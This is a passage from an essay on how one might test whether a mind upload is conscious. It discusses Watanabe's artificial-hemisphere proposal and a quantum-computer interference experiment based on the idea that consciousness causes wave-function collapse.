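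*Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes Watanabe's procedure as a route to uploading. Surgeons cut the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, place an array of electrodes at the cut, and connect each living hemisphere to an artificial one. If consciousness can spread across this connection, as it seems to across the natural fibres, the person's experience should come to include the artificial half. In *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness* (2022), Watanabe also uses the arrangement as a test. The artificial hemisphere receives the half of the visual field that the missing living hemisphere used to see. If the subject then sees the whole field as a single scene, he concludes that the artificial hemisphere must be conscious. He doesn't think the living hemisphere could see the other half by itself, because the fibres between the early visual areas mostly serve a narrow strip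 around the midline.

Suppose an artificial hemisphere replaces a woman's right one and sends exactly the signals her right hemisphere would have sent. Every neuron in her left hemisphere will then behave as it always did. If she used to say "There's a rose on the left and a tulip on the right" when shown both flowers, she will still say it. She will also say that the two belong to one scene, whether or not the artificial half experiences the rose.

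Watanabe's point about the fibres doesn't alter this. Too little information may cross for the left hemisphere to build a detailed picture of the rose, but the same was true before the operation, when she said that she saw the whole scene. The information that crossed then was enough to make her say so, and it will be enough now.

The woman herself could learn from the operation that she still sees the rose, but not that she has stopped seeing it. The same is true of the volunteer for gradual replacement. After a stroke at the back of the brain, some patients similarly lose half of their visual field and do not notice until a doctor tests them or they keep walking into door frames. Because their brains are damaged, though, their cases raise the same dispute about introspection as Anton's syndrome.

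Watanabe's test has one advantage over questioning a finished upload. Half of the subject's brain is still alive, so at least one conscious subject is almost certainly present to judge the result. But that subject can report on the artificial half only from the signals that half sends. In addition, Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two split-brain patients could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, although they could not compare things on opposite sides. A subject who could only detect and locate objects might therefore have done so without an artificial hemisphere.

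### If consciousness collapses quantum states

A different kind of test would be possible if experience had a physical effect of its own. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as spin up and spin down. Anyone who measures the particle finds it in only one of those states, and physicists disagree about when, or whether, the combination becomes a single state, an event called collapse. Eugene Wigner suggested in the 1960s that consciousness causes collapse.

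David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen developed the suggestion in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), using integrated information theory as their example of a theory for determining how conscious a system is. The simplest version, on which conscious states can never be in a superposition, implies that nobody would ever wake up. A brain on its way from unconsciousness to consciousness would first enter a superposition made up almost entirely of the unconscious state, which would collapse at once, nearly always back to unconsciousness. Chalmers and McQueen therefore prefer versions in which such superpositions are unstable but can last for a while, and collapse faster the more the experiences in them differ.

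They point out that quantum computers could in principle test such theories. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be 0, 1 or a superposition of the two. One standard operation turns a 0 into an equal superposition, and repeating the operation always turns it back into a 0, because the two ways of reaching 1 cancel out. This cancellation is called interference. If the qubit collapses between the two operations, nothing cancels, and the result is 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

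Engineers could put an upload between the two operations. They put the qubit into an equal superposition and run the upload so that it sees a red screen if the qubit is 0 and a blue screen if it is 1. If nothing collapses, the whole computer is then in a superposition of the upload seeing red and the upload seeing blue. The engineers run the entire computation backwards, which returns the upload to its original state and erases its memory of the colour. Finally, they perform the second operation on the qubit and read it. If the upload's experience caused a collapse in a fraction c of the runs, then

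P(0) = 1 − c/2.

If c is 0, they read 0 every time. If c is 1, they read 0 only half the time, so the chance of 20 zeros in a row is about one in a million.

This evidence would not depend on anything the upload said. If the engineers skipped the reversal and asked it what colour it saw, it would say "red" in half the runs and "blue" in the other half, with or without a collapse. An effect like this could therefore leave an upload's ordinary behaviour unchanged and still show up in a carefully designed experiment.

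The conditions are extremely demanding, though. The upload must run on a quantum computer as a single reversible process, together with its simulated eyes and surroundings. An ordinary program constantly overwrites old data, and engineers would have to replace every such step with one they could undo. The upload would also have to run for long enough to have an experience, perhaps half a second of its own time, without any trace of whether it saw red or blue leaving the computation. A single stray particle carrying this information away would destroy the interference just as a collapse would. If the run took 10¹⁶ operations and each had a one in 10¹⁶ chance of leaking the information, about 63 per cent of runs would leak it.

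The engineers would need control runs to tell a collapse from a leak. They could use an upload in simulated dreamless sleep, with the screen still changing colour and the computer carrying out about as many operations. They could also vary how much the two experiences differed. If interference vanished for red and blue, lasted longer for two similar shades of red, and returned in full when the upload was asleep, ordinary leaks would be a poor explanation. Some physicists think large objects collapse whether or not they are conscious, but that kind of collapse should also affect the sleeping upload.

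A result like this would be remarkable evidence that consciousness causes collapse and that the upload was conscious, although a physicist might still look for some other difference between the waking and sleeping programs to explain it. Full interference would be much harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the upload isn't conscious or that consciousness doesn't cause collapse, as most physicists already believe. To rule out the second explanation, somebody would first have to show that a being already known to be conscious causes collapse, but nobody can isolate a living person well enough to run them backwards.

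The result also would not necessarily apply to uploads on other machines. If integrated information theory is right, a person's upload might be conscious on one kind of hardware and not on another, and *Only what exists can cause* explicitly excludes quantum computers from its conclusions. An upload on a conventional computer could not take the test, because the computer's circuits constantly leak information about their states into their surroundings as heat.
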